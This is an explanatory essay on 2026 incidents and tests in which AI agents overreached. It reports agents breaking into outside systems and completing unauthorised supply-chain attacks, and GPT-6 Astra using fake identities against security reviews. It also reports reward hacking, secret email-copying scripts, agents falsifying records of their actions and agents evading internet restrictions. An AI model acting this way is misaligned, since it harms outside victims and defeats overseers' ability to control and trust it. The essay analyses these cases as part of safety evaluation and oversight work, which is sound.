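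In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed files, including some that weren't public. The same month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The two counts can't be compared, because an "incident" may be an agent looking where it shouldn't, while "losing control" suggests something worse.

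Hugging Face, the security company and the Australian government hadn't asked these agents to do anything, whereas Lemkin and PocketOS had at least chosen to use one.

### Whether overreach fades as models improve

Anthropic's three cases each involved a different model. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company and kept attacking. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded otherwise, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. The newest, a research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic calls this pattern consistent with improvement but reasonably warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

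AISI's later tests of OpenAI's models suggest the opposite. AISI gave the models a security test inside a simulation and recorded how often they completed a *supply-chain attack* on targets outside the test's scope. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

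These percentages don't measure how often Astra would do this for a customer. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it based the test on earlier incidents, so it was testing situations where it expected trouble. Signs that the environment wasn't real may also have changed Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Even after AISI made the instructions explicit about which systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on an outside target.

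The rise could also reflect greater skill, since these figures count completed attacks, not attempts. For example, if two hypothetical models each attempted a forbidden attack in 30% of runs, but the first succeeded in 21% of its attempts and the second in 97%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. AISI reports that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation, though the harm to victims is the same either way.

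OpenAI's own tests point the other way. The table puts them next to AISI's.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half as many |

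The 48% and 0% figures come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less flattering independent findings. OpenAI did include independent evaluations in its system card, the technical document it published with the model. OpenAI also warns there that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show (OpenAI).

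All three results could be right. OpenAI may have trained Astra out of common kinds of overreach while leaving some that appear under unusual pressure. If so, a firm that uses Astra for everyday coding would see fewer problems than with Sol, but the remaining ones would be worse. The early-failure argument holds only if problems become both less frequent and less severe.

Training can make overreach more common. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suppose an agent can't solve a problem but finds the answer in a hidden file. If it gets full marks, training makes it more likely to look for hidden files next time. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

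A repair can also have side effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. New compiler optimisations also introduce bugs, but developers can usually trace them to specific lines of code.

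Meanwhile, an agent that does overreach can do more damage. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its simulation of a well-defended company network. The goal was to gain administrator access to the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were available to respond, the network was small, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

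The models in this test were told to attack, so it measures their skill, not how often they overreach. But if developers halve the rate of overreach while each case becomes ten times as damaging, the total harm is five times as large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be able to take over the whole internet. His forecast may well prove too high, and people will be able to judge it by September 2027.

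### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for treating AI like earlier tools in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it mostly with methods engineers already use, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

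Much of their argument depends on the difference between capability and power. Even a very capable system can do little if nobody gives it access to anything important. Firms have good reason to withhold that access until the system has performed well on less important work, and those that don't will lose money.

The Hugging Face incident supports them in one important respect. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it hadn't been running on those tests. OpenAI made this claim with hindsight, so it may somewhat overstate how well the monitoring would have worked.

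Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to AI can weaken defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

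But nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face; they broke in. At least for computer systems, then, a capable agent can acquire power that its owner meant to withhold. The market also gave OpenAI little incentive to be careful, because Hugging Face bore much of the harm while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers or products. A firm that deletes its own database has a strong reason to be more careful, but it may take a court to create that reason when a firm's experiment damages someone else.

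Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that "normal" doesn't mean safe. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a far more alarming forecast. They all accepted that *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was unsolved, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. People who cite "normal technology" as a reason to relax are claiming more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

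### Careless tests and older runaway programs

Another reply is that these were ordinary security lapses that happened to involve AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

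Willison made much the same point about AISI's July tests. AISI had disabled safeguards and connected the agents to the internet, so he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Anthropic also considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

This is a persuasive account of who was at fault, since people made each of these decisions and better precautions would have prevented most of the harm. But it doesn't explain why the agents went where they did once they were able to. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI as saying that nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules. Yet AISI found that some agents did so even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI likewise concluded that the July break-in was as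 much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The lapses were ordinary, which isn't reassuring either. PocketOS had a forgotten key in an unrelated file, and thousands of firms must have something similar. If agents are safe only where nobody has made a common mistake, they aren't safe in most places.

A third reply is that programs have been escaping their makers' control for decades. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected some administrators to make their machines falsely report one, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines could do nothing else. People at the time guessed that this happened on 6,000 computers,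 or about a tenth of the internet. A court convicted Morris and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The US government paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a more expensive accident on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software activated an old, unused routine, which sent out a stream of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made about four million trades and lost more than $460 million. Rivals and investors rescued the firm within days, and regulators later fined it $12 million.

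These cases show that software can do enormous harm, including to strangers, without choosing anything. No one has reported a loss from an AI agent's overreach close to the size of Knight's. People also still mistake ordinary faults for something stranger. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary said an unnamed contact thought superintelligence could be behind a run of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

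But programmers had written every action that Morris's and Knight's programs could take, so investigators could find Morris's one-in-seven rule or Knight's old routine by reading the code. Once administrators closed the flaws that Morris's worm relied on, it could not look for others. The agents at OpenAI could look for other flaws. In early July, staff rebuilt the system that agents had been misusing, and by 8 July agents were misusing the new one.

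METR also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all of these falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. People repair software by studying what it did, and an ordinary bug doesn't interfere with that evidence. Thompson's sabotaged compiler did conceal the sabotage, but only because a person had designed it to.

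### Pauses and a shelved release

After the July break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model chiefly responsible, which it had never meant to release. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it did plan to release (for two weeks, according to Axios) and moved staff to security and alignment. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some training after its own incidents.

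In late September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh (2026), in *AI*). The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

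The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were unusual because they stopped the companies from making and testing models. There were precedents for delaying a release, as GCC's developers do for some serious bugs, and for switching a system off until it was safe, as Amazon did with its faulty address automation in 2025. But a compiler under development can't hurt anyone until somebody uses the programs it produces, whereas these models attacked outsiders before any customers used them.

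It's also harder to tell when the problem is over. GCC's developers could check a repair by rerunning the program that had failed. OpenAI says it has added, or begun to add, monitors, better isolation for its tests and rewards for agents that stop when a task is impossible. Each should lower the rate of overreach, but none comes with a test that would show the rate is low enough. In mid-November, about seven weeks after the reports about GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

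OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume. An airliner's manufacturer, by comparison, has to satisfy a regulator before it can skip a required check by relying on a compiler. California has asked a court to impose conditions on OpenAI, but the case had only begun by December 2026. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned remedies would work (The Decoder).

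OpenAI's reports are detailed, as Amazon's were after its outages, but OpenAI has gone further by allowing outside scrutiny. In November it announced a pilot that gives four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.
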